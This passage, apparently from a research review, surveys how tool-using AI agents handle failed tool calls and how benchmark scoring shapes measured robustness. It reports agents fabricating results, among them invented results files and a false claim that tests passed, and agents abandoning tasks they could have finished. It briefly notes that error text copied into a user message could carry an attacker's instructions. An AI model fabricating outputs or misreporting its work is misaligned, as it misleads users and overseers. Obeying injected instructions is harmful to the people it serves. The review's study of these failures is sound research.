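Rules of this kind also often miss some kinds of error. Panthi and Abdelfattah tested the checker on faults modelled on real incidents and written without reference to its rules. It caught 25 of 30 errors in structured values, such as numbers and categories, but only 6 of 27 hidden in plausible text.

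False alarms are another cost, and they matter more when real faults are rare. If a fraction $f$ of responses are silently wrong, and the checker flags a fraction $d$ of those and a fraction $a$ of the good ones, then the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{fd}{fd + (1-f)a}$$

On ToolMaze, the checker flagged 79.6% of wrong responses ($d$) and 1.39% of correct ones ($a$). At these rates, 86% of alarms are real if one response in ten is wrong, but only 37% are if one in a hundred is wrong. In 114 pairs of runs with working tools, agents completed 74 tasks with the checker and 74 without it. Five tasks succeeded only with the checker, and five others only without it.

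An agent can save money by checking only the responses that matter most. A booking agent, for example, can check the flight, date and fare just before it pays, since a wrong search result usually does little harm until then. Such checks would not have helped with AMPSphere or ClinVar, where the missing information never reaches the agent. The people who maintain the interfaces and wrappers should fix those faults, or at least disclose them in the response.

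## Retrying, switching tools or stopping

Once an agent has noticed a failure, it has to choose a response. Woo and colleagues separate temporary errors, errors that the agent can fix by changing its call, and errors that it cannot fix at all. They treat some errors, such as a missing file, as ambiguous, because the agent may need another path, another command or a report to the user. Other permanent faults stop one tool but leave a different one working. For the flight task, the main choices look like this:

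| Fault | Example | Right response | Typical wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary | `FlightSearch` returns error 503, service unavailable | Repeat the same call | Tell the user that the search is impossible |
| Bad argument | The date "March 8th" has the wrong form | Change the argument that the error names | Send the same date again |
| Permanent, with another route | One flight provider has closed but a second still works | Use the other tool | Keep calling the closed provider |
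| Permanent, with no other route | `BookFlight` needs a permission that the agent lacks | Stop and tell the user | Invent a booking number |

### How many times to retry

An error message often leaves open whether a fault is temporary. Let $t$ be the chance that it is, and $c$ the chance that one retry clears a temporary fault. After $k$ failed retries, the chance that the fault is temporary has dropped to

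$$\frac{t(1-c)^k}{t(1-c)^k + 1 - t}$$

With $t = 0.8$ and $c = 0.5$, the probability that the fault is temporary is 67% after one failed retry, 50% after two and 33% after three. One or two retries are reasonable, but each failure strengthens the case for switching tools or stopping, even if the error message stays the same. In ToolMaze, a second failure always means that the fault is permanent, but this isn't guaranteed with real services.

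Retrying is also risky for tools that take actions. A call to `BookFlight` may time out because the airline's confirmation got lost, and retrying could then book the flight twice. Woo and colleagues want retry advice limited to calls that only read data, calls that are safe to repeat, and systems that detect duplicates. For other calls, they say the software should first check whether the earlier attempt went through, for instance by looking up the user's bookings. Their software does not yet do this, and they did not measure how often agents duplicate an action.

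### Finding another route

*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents switch tools when their first choice stops working. The benchmark uses questions that people had written for databases, keeping only those with at least two solutions. For example, one function can list the salaries of everyone who reports to a manager called Payam, but the agent can also use a second function to find Payam's employee number and a third to list the people who report to that number. There are 830 test questions and 4,450 functions. The functions have uninformative names such as `function_987`, so the agent has to search their descriptions.

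When the agent calls a function that belongs to a correct solution, the test software replaces that function with a version that always fails. The agent can still solve the task by the other route. It receives an error message that the function is unavailable, with a suggestion to try a different one.

| Model | Accuracy, all functions working | Accuracy, first choice broken | Square of the first column |
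|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% | 17.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% | 41.1% |

Accuracy fell by 19 to 30 points. A broken function means the agent has to find two routes instead of one, so Wang and colleagues set too strict a standard when they argue that it should ideally make no difference. If the second route were as hard to find as the first, and the two searches were independent, accuracy would be the square of the clean rate. This estimate, shown in the last column, is close to the results on average. Much of the drop could therefore come from having to repeat a difficult search rather than from misunderstanding the error message. The estimate is probably somewhat low, since an agent that has found one route is likely to be working on an easier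 question, so poor recovery may also explain some of the drop, especially in Gemini and Qwen.

A version without the search supports this reading. When Qwen's instructions included only the three relevant functions, breaking one lowered its accuracy only slightly. When they also included about 80 irrelevant functions, its accuracy after a failure was below 40%.

Wang and colleagues sorted the failed runs into four classes. The table gives the share of each for two of the models.

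| Class of failure | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Search: the right function never appeared in the results | 57.1% | 52.6% |
| Identification: it appeared, but the agent never used it | 25.5% | 24.6% |
| Chaining: the agent found only one of the functions it needed, or used them out of order | 12.3% | 8.6% |
| Tool use: the agent tried the right function but gave up on using it correctly | 6.1% | 14.1% |

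These shares reflect the difficulty of the benchmark as much as recovery. Gemini failed 489 questions with a broken function, but it would have failed about 237 anyway at its failure rate when no function was broken. The length of the backup plan mattered little. Gemini succeeded on 43.2% of questions when the plan needed several calls and on 38.3% when it needed one.

### Giving up too early or too late

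Agents can also abandon a task that one more call would have completed. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "strategic defeatism". Its benchmark has more than 300 tools, about half of them in seven simulated applications for messaging, shopping, share trading and other everyday uses. A random seed controls the starting data and the failures, so a tester can repeat a run exactly.

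In one example, GPT-5.1 had to like a contact's latest post. The call failed with a network error message that included an instruction to try again. GPT-5.1 did not try again and told the user that it couldn't complete the action. The reference solution calls a tool named `acc_network`, which speeds up the connection, and then repeats the failed call.

Li and colleagues found this habit especially common in GPT-5, although their published results are for GPT-5.1. That model completed 19.1% of the 47 tasks, compared with 55.3% for Gemini 3 Flash and 93.6% for human volunteers with the same tools. It made 2.9 calls per task, while Gemini 3 Flash and the volunteers each made nearly 11.

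However, giving up after an error can explain less than half of GPT-5.1's failures. It failed 81% of its tasks but averaged only about 0.33 failed calls per task, so at most a third of its tasks contained a failed call. In the other failures, it must have stopped early or gone wrong without meeting an error message. Stopping early did at least limit the damage, since GPT-5.1 made fewer unwanted changes than any other model. Later OpenAI models seem to recover from errors more often, judging by the live-server results in MCP-Atlas.

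Other agents carry on when they should stop. Wang and colleagues gave two models questions that none of the available functions could answer. Llama 3.3 often stopped before using all its turns, but Qwen2.5 generally kept trying.

An agent that neither succeeds nor stops may invent a result. Woo and colleagues had a coding agent, Qwen Code, fetch data from a service that always refused access and write a results file. The agent ran once on each of six small projects with Qwen3-8B and once with Qwen3-32B. With Qwen3-8B, it averaged 7.7 requests per run and wrote a results file in two runs. With Qwen3-32B, it averaged 3.8 requests and wrote a file in three. The agent had no data, so it must have made up the contents. A keyword check counted seven of the 12 final messages as reports of the access problem. But one of those seven claimed that the tests had passed, another only listed possible causes,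 and two came with an invented file.

### Asking a person for help

An agent that stops may still be able to finish the task if the user can supply what is missing. *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (Treviño, Contant and colleagues, 2025) compares two situations in which such help might be useful. Its benchmark, FAIL-TaLMs, has 906 real tools and 575 ordinary tasks. The researchers made 599 variants by deleting a necessary detail from the request, such as the city in a weather question, and another 575 by removing a necessary tool from the agent's list.

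The agent attempted the tasks with and without a tool that let it ask a person a question. The table gives pass rates, as judged by GPT-4o.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing missing | 67% | 68% |
| Detail missing, no help | 31% | 36% |
| Detail missing, help available | 61% | 61% |
| Tool missing, no help | 25% | 28% |
| Tool missing, help available | 25% | 28% |

Help nearly closed the gap when a detail was missing but had no effect when a tool was missing. This is partly because a person could not easily replace some of the missing tools, such as a rocket simulator. Treviño and colleagues counted 314 of these. Without such a tool, the best an agent can do is report honestly that it can't solve the user's problem, but the grader checked only whether the response had solved it, so a correct refusal would probably have failed.

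The other 261 tools did simple jobs that a person could have done, such as telling a joke. With these tools, Claude's pass rate rose by only two points and GPT-4o's by one. Claude asked in only 19% of these tasks and GPT-4o in 15%, compared with 61% and 58% when a detail was missing.

Agents that recognised a problem did not reliably ask for help. When Treviño and colleagues asked Claude directly whether it had the right tools, it expressed doubt in 85% of the tasks with an irreplaceable missing tool, but it sought help in only 27% of those tasks. GPT-4o usually expressed no doubt, and sometimes it succeeded anyway. For example, if a user asks how the stock market is doing without naming a company or an index, the S&P 500 is a sensible guess. Such guesses help explain how agents passed about a third of the tasks with a missing detail before they had any help.

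These rates come from 2024 models and are out of date, but an agent still needs to ask the user for a missing detail, and to find a substitute or refuse when a tool is missing.

### Where the error appears in the conversation

How a model responds to an error also depends on how the surrounding software presents it. Normally, the error appears in the tool's output. Woo and colleagues first tested eight open models on 60 invented scenarios, varying where the error appeared and whether it came with a sentence of advice. For a temporary fault, the advice was that repeating the call should work. In the "moved" versions, the software deleted the failed call and described it in the user's earlier message.

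The table shows how often each model correctly repeated its call after a temporary fault.

| Model | Error in tool response | Same, with advice | Error moved | Moved, with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 43% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12% | 23% | 95% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
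| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 42% | 78% | 97% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32% | 55% | 92% | 100% |

The first column may show that the seven models other than Llama were inclined to stop, rather than that they were bad at recognising a temporary fault. They also stopped, correctly, after every unfixable error. Llama repeated nearly every call and stopped after only 2% of unfixable errors. Either habit would have looked like good judgement in a test that had only the kind of fault it suited.

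Moving the error made some models call again when they should have stopped. Without advice, Qwen2.5-7B's rate of correct stopping fell from 100% to 30%, and Qwen3-8B's fell to 60%. The advice restored both to 100%, but Llama still never stopped, even when instructed not to call any tool again. Llama did stop in 59 of 60 cases when the failed call stayed in the record and a new user message followed it.

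A second study therefore compared five ways of presenting the same failure to 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

| Form | Failed call in the record | What the software adds |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Kept | Nothing |
| Advice only | Kept | Advice at the end of the tool response |
| Earlier note | Removed | A description of the failure, with advice, in the user's earlier message |
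| Replacement note | Removed | The same text in a new user message |
| Later note | Kept | The same text in a new user message after the failure |

Woo and colleagues chose the later note as the best general form. On new invented scenarios, the smaller models chose the right action 3.9 percentage points more often with the later note than with the earlier one, and the larger models 5.3 points more often. Nearly all of this gain came from the Llama models, and the average difference disappeared without the two most affected. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, stopped after 95% of unfixable errors with the unchanged form, 2% with the earlier note and 100% with the later note. Qwen2.5-7B did slightly worse with the later note.

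Results were lower in longer, more realistic records. The researchers inserted errors at 30 places in real Qwen Code sessions and tested one smaller and one larger model. With the later note, the models chose the right action in 56% and 58% of cases, each 34 percentage points higher than with the unchanged form. The note specified what kind of response to make, so these experiments measure both how well a model follows advice and how well it reads an error.

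### What the surrounding software can recover

In those two studies, the researchers knew what kind of error they had created, but a real system has to identify it. Woo and colleagues therefore added detection rules and the later note to their own inference engine, the program that runs the model and prepares its input. They tested them on explicit errors from ToolMaze, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and two with 32 to 70 billion.

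| ToolMaze pass rate, without → with the addition | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 61.0% → 60.0% | 83.0% → 86.0% |
| Temporary fault | 2.7% → 28.3% | 45.0% → 55.0% |
| Permanent fault | 48.3% → 51.0% | 51.0% → 62.0% |

The gains, averaged over the two kinds of fault, are 14.2 points for the smaller models and 10.5 for the larger ones. In these tasks, an agent passes after a permanent fault by stopping, not by completing the original request, so the last row does not measure success at finding another tool.

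The detection rules gave correct advice for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors, wrong advice for 3.9% and none for the rest. When the advice was based on the exact fault the researchers had injected, the gains over no advice were about 31 and 29 points, even though the advice stayed in the tool response. The program that runs a tool can often determine why a call failed, so it could label the error before the model receives it.

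The addition did not help on Loud/Quiet, Kraishan's set of multi-turn tasks. Scores on explicit errors changed by −1.1 points for the smaller models and +0.5 for the larger ones. The detection rules treat a missing tool as ambiguous, so the agent got no advice for that fault. Timeouts and renamed arguments also left little room for improvement, since they had barely affected the final state in Kraishan's own runs.

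The main benefit for the coding agent was in stopping. When the data service refused access, the agent now reported the problem in all 12 runs, sent one request per run and never invented a file. When the fault was temporary, Qwen3-32B passed all six tasks, up from three, but Qwen3-8B passed two, down from three. Six tasks per model are too few for firm conclusions.

The surrounding software can also cause failures. Woo and colleagues ran Llama-3.3-70B on ToolMaze tasks with no injected fault, using the same model file in two inference engines. The model passed 82% of the tasks in their own engine and 24% in llama.cpp, a widely used alternative. On Loud/Quiet, at least 120 Llama-3.1-8B runs ended with an error in each of three other engines. One engine could not interpret the model's calls, and the other two rejected records that contained several calls in one turn.

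Woo and colleagues' engine at first failed to recognise any of Qwen2.5-7B's calls in 1,734 replies, because the model had copied doubled brackets from an example in its instructions. Counting such runs as agent failures wrongly attributes a fault in the program that reads the output to the model. Comparisons of live agents should therefore report how many calls the software failed to read and how many requests it rejected.

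Rewriting the conversation also carries a security risk. The note copies the tool's error text into a user message, where a model may give it more authority than it would in a tool result. An attacker who controls the tool could put instructions in that text.

### Learning from failed calls

Training can change how a model responds without extra advice at run time. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO*, based their method on GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task. An attempt $i$ with reward $R_i$ gets the score

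$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and spread of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely. If all eight attempts fail in the same way, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

Fission-GRPO uses the failures in three steps:

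1. The model makes several attempts at a task and learns from them in the usual way.
2. The software picks out the failed calls and adds an error message to each. For a malformed call, the message comes from fixed rules. For a well-formed but wrong call, a second model writes it. This model has the correct answer but must not reveal it.
3. The first model makes several new attempts from the point just after the error, and learns which of them recover.

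Like DAgger, this method trains a model in situations that its own mistakes create. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues trained on 630 examples and tested on BFCL's multi-turn tasks and on customer-service tasks from τ-bench and its successor, τ²-bench. The scores for Qwen3-8B are percentages. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that corrects a bias related to answer length.

| Training | BFCL | τ-bench retail | τ-bench airline | τ²-bench retail | τ²-bench airline | τ²-bench telecom |
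|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.75 | 35.7 | 23.2 | 29.8 | 28.0 | 40.0 |
| GRPO | 42.75 | 39.1 | 36.0 | 28.1 | 26.0 | 52.5 |
| Dr. GRPO | 44.88 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 39.5 | 34.0 | 35.0 |
| Fission-GRPO | 46.75 | 51.3 | 40.0 | 36.8 | 32.0 | 55.0 |

Ordinary GRPO produced 14 of the 18 points gained on BFCL, and practice with failed calls added the other four. The rate of recovery after an error rose by 5.7 points and the rate of success without any error by 1.75, so most of the benefit seems to come from recovery. With the same number of updates, Fission-GRPO still beat GRPO by 5.0 points in one comparison and 2.4 in another, so more training alone does not explain the benefit.

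Specific error messages raised the score more than repeated attempts did. With one generic message for every failure, the BFCL score was 44.0, 1.25 points above GRPO. Specific messages added another 2.75 points. The agents in the travel-planning study received only generic messages.

The customer-service results show that the skill carries over to unfamiliar tools, although Dr. GRPO did better on two of the five sets. They do not show that it carries over to unfamiliar kinds of failure. All the training errors came from the model's own bad calls, so it had no practice with outages, where the right response is to repeat a correct call.

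Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025), in *PALADIN*, trained models on tool failures directly. They inserted timeouts, malformed outputs and other faults into ToolBench trajectories, and GPT-5 rewrote what followed to include a recovery. This produced more than 50,000 examples. The training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$$

The first term is the usual penalty for departing from a successful example. The second applies the same penalty only to the recovery steps, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. At run time, PALADIN also compares each error with a list of at least 55 known failures and applies the recovery recorded for the closest match.

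Separate tests make it possible to distinguish these two parts. The table gives the share of failures from which each agent recovered.

| Model | No extra training | Trained on successes only | PALADIN without the list | PALADIN with the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8% | 32.8% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 37.7% | 33.5% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| AM-Thinking-V1 | 49.9% | 51.4% | 81.2% | 96.1% |
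| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8% | 49.2% | 48.6% | 79.8% |

Examples of recovery helped three of the models far more than examples of success did. The fourth, Llama, did no better with recovery examples until it also had the list, which added 15 to 31 points across the four models. A good part of PALADIN's performance therefore comes from advice given at run time, as in Bench2Robust and the delivery study.

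The recovery rates are probably higher than they would be with real tools. GPT-5 wrote the recoveries used for training, simulated the tools and graded the results, with guidelines that specified which recoveries to expect. A model trained on GPT-5's preferred responses has an advantage when GPT-5 also grades it.

Vuddanti and colleagues also report a test on errors that were absent from the list, but the reported recovery rates match the main results to one decimal place for all four models, so it is doubtful that they come from a separate test. A clearer test would leave a whole kind of failure out of both the training and the list. For example, researchers could train an agent on timeouts and rate limits, then see what it does when a tool's interface changes.

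## How scoring choices change the measured gap

Two studies of the same agent on the same tasks can report different gaps because they score the runs differently. The differences are largest when an agent makes a mistake and repairs it, since some scoring methods count that run as a success and others count it as a failure.

### Two runs under four scoring methods

Suppose the flight-booking agent makes three calls:

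1. `FlightSearch("Ithaca", "Charlotte", "March 8th")`, which returns an error about the date
2. `FlightSearch("Ithaca", "Charlotte", "2022-03-08")`, which returns flight F3633405
3. `BookFlight("F3633405")`, which confirms the booking.

The gold calls are the correct search and the booking. In another run of the same task, the agent searches correctly the first time, but `BookFlight` times out. The agent apologises and stops, so the user has no flight.

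| Scoring method | Mistake repaired, flight booked | Timeout, no flight |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the gold calls | Fail | Pass |
| Final state | Pass | Fail |
| Milestones (correct search, booking in the database) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Model judge | Depends on its instructions | Fail, if the judge is accurate |

Exact match scores both runs incorrectly. The repaired run fails because it has an extra call, although its F1 is 0.8. The abandoned run passes because the agent wrote both gold calls, and exact match does not check whether they worked. The pass rate in Ask-before-Plan follows this rule and ignores duplicates, so repeating an identical call after a timeout does not lower the pass rate.

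Final-state scoring does not consider the actions an agent took to reach the result. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) compare the database at the end of a customer-service conversation with the correct one. The malformed search does not change the database, so even ten such searches would not affect the comparison. Any sequence of actions that produces the correct database passes this comparison, although Lu and colleagues describe τ-bench as requiring a single sequence, with no room for error correction. Yao, Shinn and colleagues treat a matching database as necessary but not sufficient for success.

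The measured gap also depends on how much of the final state the grader compares. If the timed-out booking had gone through and the agent booked again, a check that the user has a seat would pass, but a comparison of the whole database would show two bookings. According to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), the AppWorld benchmark tests for unintended changes as well as for task completion.

A model judge that reads only the final answer cannot detect the bad date. One that reads the whole record may or may not penalize the mistake. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o to rate the severity of errors. It instructs the judge to rate recoverable problems near the bottom of the scale and to note when the agent recovered.

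An inaccurate judge also shrinks the gap. If it misjudges a fraction $e$ of runs, whether they succeeded or failed, then

$$\text{measured drop} = (1 - 2e) \times \text{true drop}$$

On StableToolBench, GPT-4 Turbo misjudged about 26% of answers. At that rate, a true drop of 20 points would appear as a drop of about 10 points.

### Milestones and partial credit

ToolSandbox scores each run against a list of milestones, which are events that have to happen. When a user wants to send a text message and the phone's cellular service is off, there are four:

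- the service is on
- the agent has looked up the contact
- the agent has then called the messaging tool with the right arguments
- the message is in the database.

The software compares each milestone $v_i$ with the state of the run at each turn and gives a similarity between 0 and 1. It then looks for the assignment $f$ of milestones to turns that has the highest average similarity and respects the required order:

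$$\text{score} = \max_f \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{sim}(v_i, f(v_i))$$

The score drops to zero if the agent triggers a "minefield", an event that must not happen. In one task, the agent cannot find out the current time, so it would have to invent a value to call the tool that compares two times. GPT-4 called the tool and scored zero.

A first attempt to send the message while the service is off does not lower the score, because the software searches only for the best match. Lu and colleagues report the number of turns separately. Milestone scoring therefore hides a repaired error almost as completely as final-state scoring does, unless the designers define the error as a minefield.

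Partial credit also reduces the measured effect of failures. Suppose a failing tool causes one run in five to end like the abandoned booking. The final-state score drops by 20 points, but the milestone score drops by only 10. But milestones do show where a run went wrong. In one example, GPT-4o turned on the settings it needed and requested its location, then ran out of turns. Writing milestones takes a lot of expert work, which Lu and colleagues say makes the method hard to extend.

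### Counting the runs without an invalid call

Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, propose reporting the errors on the way to the result alongside the result itself. A prefix is the part of a run from its first call up to some later one. It is executable if every call in it is valid, which means that the tool exists, the arguments have the right form, any values the call refers to are available, and the environment accepts it. A program checks this by replaying the calls, without a model judge or a list of gold calls. The main measures are:

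- First-error depth: the position of the first invalid call. It is 1 for the repaired flight booking. If a run of $T$ calls has no invalid call, its depth is $T + 1$.
- Trajectory executability rate: the share of runs with no invalid call.
- Recovery rate: of the runs with at least one invalid call, the share that still complete the task.

Let $q$ be the share of runs with no invalid call, $s$ the success rate in those runs, and $r$ the success rate in the others, which is the recovery rate. Then

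$$\text{success} = qs + (1-q)r$$

In one test, Llama-4 Maverick attempted 200 multi-turn BFCL tasks. Only 10 runs had no invalid call, and all 10 succeeded. Of the other 190, 138 succeeded. So $q = 0.05$, $s = 1$ and $r = 0.726$, and

$$0.05 \times 1 + 0.95 \times 0.726 = 0.74$$

If a score counted every run with an invalid call as a failure, only the first term, $qs$, would remain. Llama-4 Maverick's success rate would fall from 74% to 5% without any change in what it did. The two scores differ by $(1-q)r$, so the choice between them matters most for agents that make many errors and repair them.

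Rezaeian and colleagues compared four agents on 200 tasks from each of two benchmarks. The first was plain ReAct. The second also wrote a plan but did not have to follow it. The third had the plan as an explicit guide. The fourth did too, but a language model first checked the plan for missing arguments, unavailable values and similar problems, and sent it back for revision if necessary. The results for GPT-5.4 are:

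| Agent | BFCL: no invalid call | BFCL: recovery | BFCL: success | ToolSandbox: no invalid call | ToolSandbox: recovery | ToolSandbox: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 69% | 0% | 61% | 74% | 27% | 59% |
| Optional plan | 78% | 0% | 78% | 82% | 17% | 61% |
| Unchecked plan | 47% | 88% | 94% | 48% | 73% | 69% |
| Checked plan | 94% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 15% | 63% |

The agent with the unchecked plan had the highest success rate on ToolSandbox and tied for the highest on BFCL, but fewer than half of its runs were free of invalid calls. When the plan was checked first, 94% of runs on each benchmark were free of them. Scoring only final success would give no reason to prefer the checked plan. If every run with an invalid call counted as a failure, the checked plan would have a success rate of 94% on BFCL, compared with 47% for the unchecked plan, and the rates on ToolSandbox would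 be about 62% and 32%.

An agent can have a low recovery rate without being bad at recovering. With the checked plan, only 12 BFCL runs had an invalid call, so the rate of 0% is very uncertain. ReAct's 0% comes from 61 runs and is harder to explain, since BFCL lets an agent correct a failed call and still pass. The agents probably made different kinds of errors. Rezaeian and colleagues report the average share of each run that came before the first invalid call. In runs with an error, this works out at about 13% with the unchecked plan and 44% with ReAct. The unchecked plan caused mistakes near the start, when the agent still had most of its ten allowed actions left.

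An invalid call is not always a bad sign. On ToolSandbox, the agent with the unchecked plan succeeded in about 65% of the runs without an invalid call and 73% of those with one. Some ToolSandbox tasks suit trial and error, because the agent may learn that the phone has no service only when a message fails. A rejected call there does no harm and gives the agent useful information. It would be harmful if the service charged for the call or locked the account after several bad attempts.

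The benefit of checking did not carry over to a third benchmark. On 164 airline and retail tasks from τ³-bench, a successor to τ-bench, 93% to 95% of GPT-5.4's runs had no invalid call, whichever agent it used. In a separate comparison that started every run from the same plan, the most thorough check changed that share by 0.6 percentage points (95% interval −1.8 to 3.0) and added about 41,000 tokens and three minutes per task. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that a plan soon goes out of date when a user keeps adding information, but they did not test this.

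Measures such as executability rate check whether an agent's calls are valid, not whether they are correct. If the agent books a real flight on the wrong day, every call is still valid. An outdated fare returned without an error also causes no invalid calls, so a high executability rate is weak evidence of how well an agent handles silent failures.

### Repeating the same task

An agent can succeed once and fail the next time. Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced a measure of consistency, pass^k, which is the chance that $k$ attempts at the same task all succeed. It differs from pass@k, the chance that at least one does. If an agent succeeds in $c_i$ of $m$ runs of task $i$, the estimate over $N$ tasks is

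$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\binom{c_i}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of $k$ runs in which every run succeeded. With 8 successes in 10 runs and $k = 3$, it is 56/120, or 47%. Cubing the success rate of 0.8 gives 51%. This method overestimates on average because it can count the same successful run more than once in a group.

Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different pass^4 scores. An agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest has a pass^4 of 60%, while one with a 60% chance of success on every task has a pass^4 of about 13%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) treats this variation between tasks as central to interpreting repeated runs.

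Pass^k can also enlarge a gap. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of completing each task when its tools work and an 80% chance when they fail. Its single-attempt success rate drops by 10 points, but its pass^4 drops by 25, from 66% to 41%. Both figures are correct, but a reader who compares one study's pass^4 with another's average success rate would think that failures did far more damage in the first.

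Recent models still vary between attempts. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) ran each analysis task three times, and its pass^3 score required every decision to be correct in all three attempts. On tasks where the agent should stop, GPT-6 Astra was steady, with a pass^3 equal to its pass@3, which requires only one correct attempt. GLM-5.3-Flash was unreliable on these tasks and steadier on those where it should go ahead, while Claude Sonnet 5 showed the opposite pattern. On tasks where the agent should divert, 11 of the 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero.

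An agent's average score can stay steady across runs even when its results on individual scenarios change. *AgentLens* (2026) ran GLM-5.1 five times on a coding benchmark, and the model's overall score had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100. But it passed 16 of the 32 scenarios in some runs and failed them in others.

An agent's average success rate can vary between runs by more than many published improvements. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran each of 12 agent configurations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the measured gap between one run without exceptions and one run with them has a margin of error of about 4 points. With five runs of each, the margin falls to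 about 2 points.

### A fault-robustness score near its ceiling

Rabanser and colleagues measure reliability separately from average success. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on customer-service tasks from τ-bench and general-assistant questions from GAIA. Their measure of fault robustness is

$$R_{\text{fault}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy with faults}}{\text{accuracy without faults}},\ 1\right)$$

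Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved only slightly over two years, while accuracy rose steadily. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every attempt, and many were sensitive to how the request was worded. But fault robustness was close to its maximum of 1 for most models, and the researchers conclude that agents handle technical failures gracefully.

This conclusion seems to conflict with the large drops in Bench2Robust and ToolMaze, but the difference may lie in how many faults reached the agent. The published pseudocode selects 20% of calls for a fault. The software around the tool then tries up to three times to complete the call normally, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. The agent receives a fault only if all three tries fail:

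$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.021$$

If the experiment followed this pseudocode, the agent saw about 2% of its calls fail, and roughly four out of five ten-call tasks had no failures. Even a weak agent would do well under these conditions. In Bench2Robust, the untreated Qwen3-4B lost most of its successes at a 40% failure rate, but the formula that fits the model's results predicts that it would have a fault robustness of 0.92 to 0.95 here. The high scores are therefore weak evidence that models recover well.

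Capping the ratio at 1 also hides some of the noise. If faults have no effect, the score with faults will sometimes be higher than the score without them by chance. With the cap, these cases all become 1, so readers can't use their size to judge how far to trust small drops.

The framework measures an agent's consistency on a task as $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the fraction of runs in which it succeeds. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36, while one that fails all five scores 1. The measure is meant to be independent of ability, so an agent can raise its consistency score by failing more often.

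### Other choices that move the gap

A drop in success can be measured in points or as a share of the clean score, and the two measures can rank agents differently. On Bench2Robust's telecom tasks, GLM-4.7 lost more points than Qwen3-235B (21.1 against 11.4) but a smaller share of its clean score (24% against 31%).

"Recovery rate" also has several meanings. Lewandowska's *Beyond Success Rate* scores each fault separately and counts it as recovered if the agent's next action is sensible. Rezaeian and colleagues score whole runs and count a run as recovered only if the agent completes the task. An agent that responds sensibly to three of four faults and then fails the task has a recovery rate of 75% by the first definition and 0% by the second.

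Including runs where the fault never occurred makes the measured drop in success smaller. In Kraishan's experiment, the missing-tool fault occurred in 71% of runs. If it had lowered success by 20 points in those runs and had no effect on the rest, the overall drop would have been about 14 points. But leaving out the other runs may favor runs that were already going well, because an agent has to get far enough to call the broken tool. It is fairer to compare the runs where the fault occurred with clean runs in which the agent called the same tool.

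Researchers may also discard runs that they consider broken. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that excludes infrastructure failures, such as a dead sandbox or exhausted credit, before it calculates reliability. This makes sense if the aim is to measure the agent alone. However, the system treats a run with no tool calls as one sign of an infrastructure failure, and such a run could also come from an agent that gave up immediately. Excluding those runs would make the agent look more reliable.

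Step limits widen the gap most on longer tasks, which leave fewer steps for recovery.

Credit for stopping can make a weak agent look careful. On ToolSandbox tasks made impossible by a missing tool, Mistral-7B scored 76.8 and GPT-4o 42.0, but across all tasks Mistral-7B scored 29.8 and GPT-4o 73.0. Mistral-7B often failed to call tools when it should have, so it triggered few minefields. If a benchmark has many permanent failures and gives credit for stopping, an agent that stops at every error will have a small gap.

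With a small set of tasks, a few results can create or remove a gap. Rabanser and colleagues used 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each remaining task is worth almost 4 percentage points. Running each task more times reduces the noise from the agent but does not make the 26 tasks more representative.

Paired tests make better use of the tasks available. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies one to the same tasks in two settings. Let $b$ be the number of tasks that pass only with working tools and $c$ the number that pass only with failing tools. The test statistic is

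$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. On 100 tasks, a drop of 8 points could come from $b = 12$ and $c = 4$, which gives 4.0. It could also come from $b = 22$ and $c = 14$, which gives 1.8 and could easily be chance.

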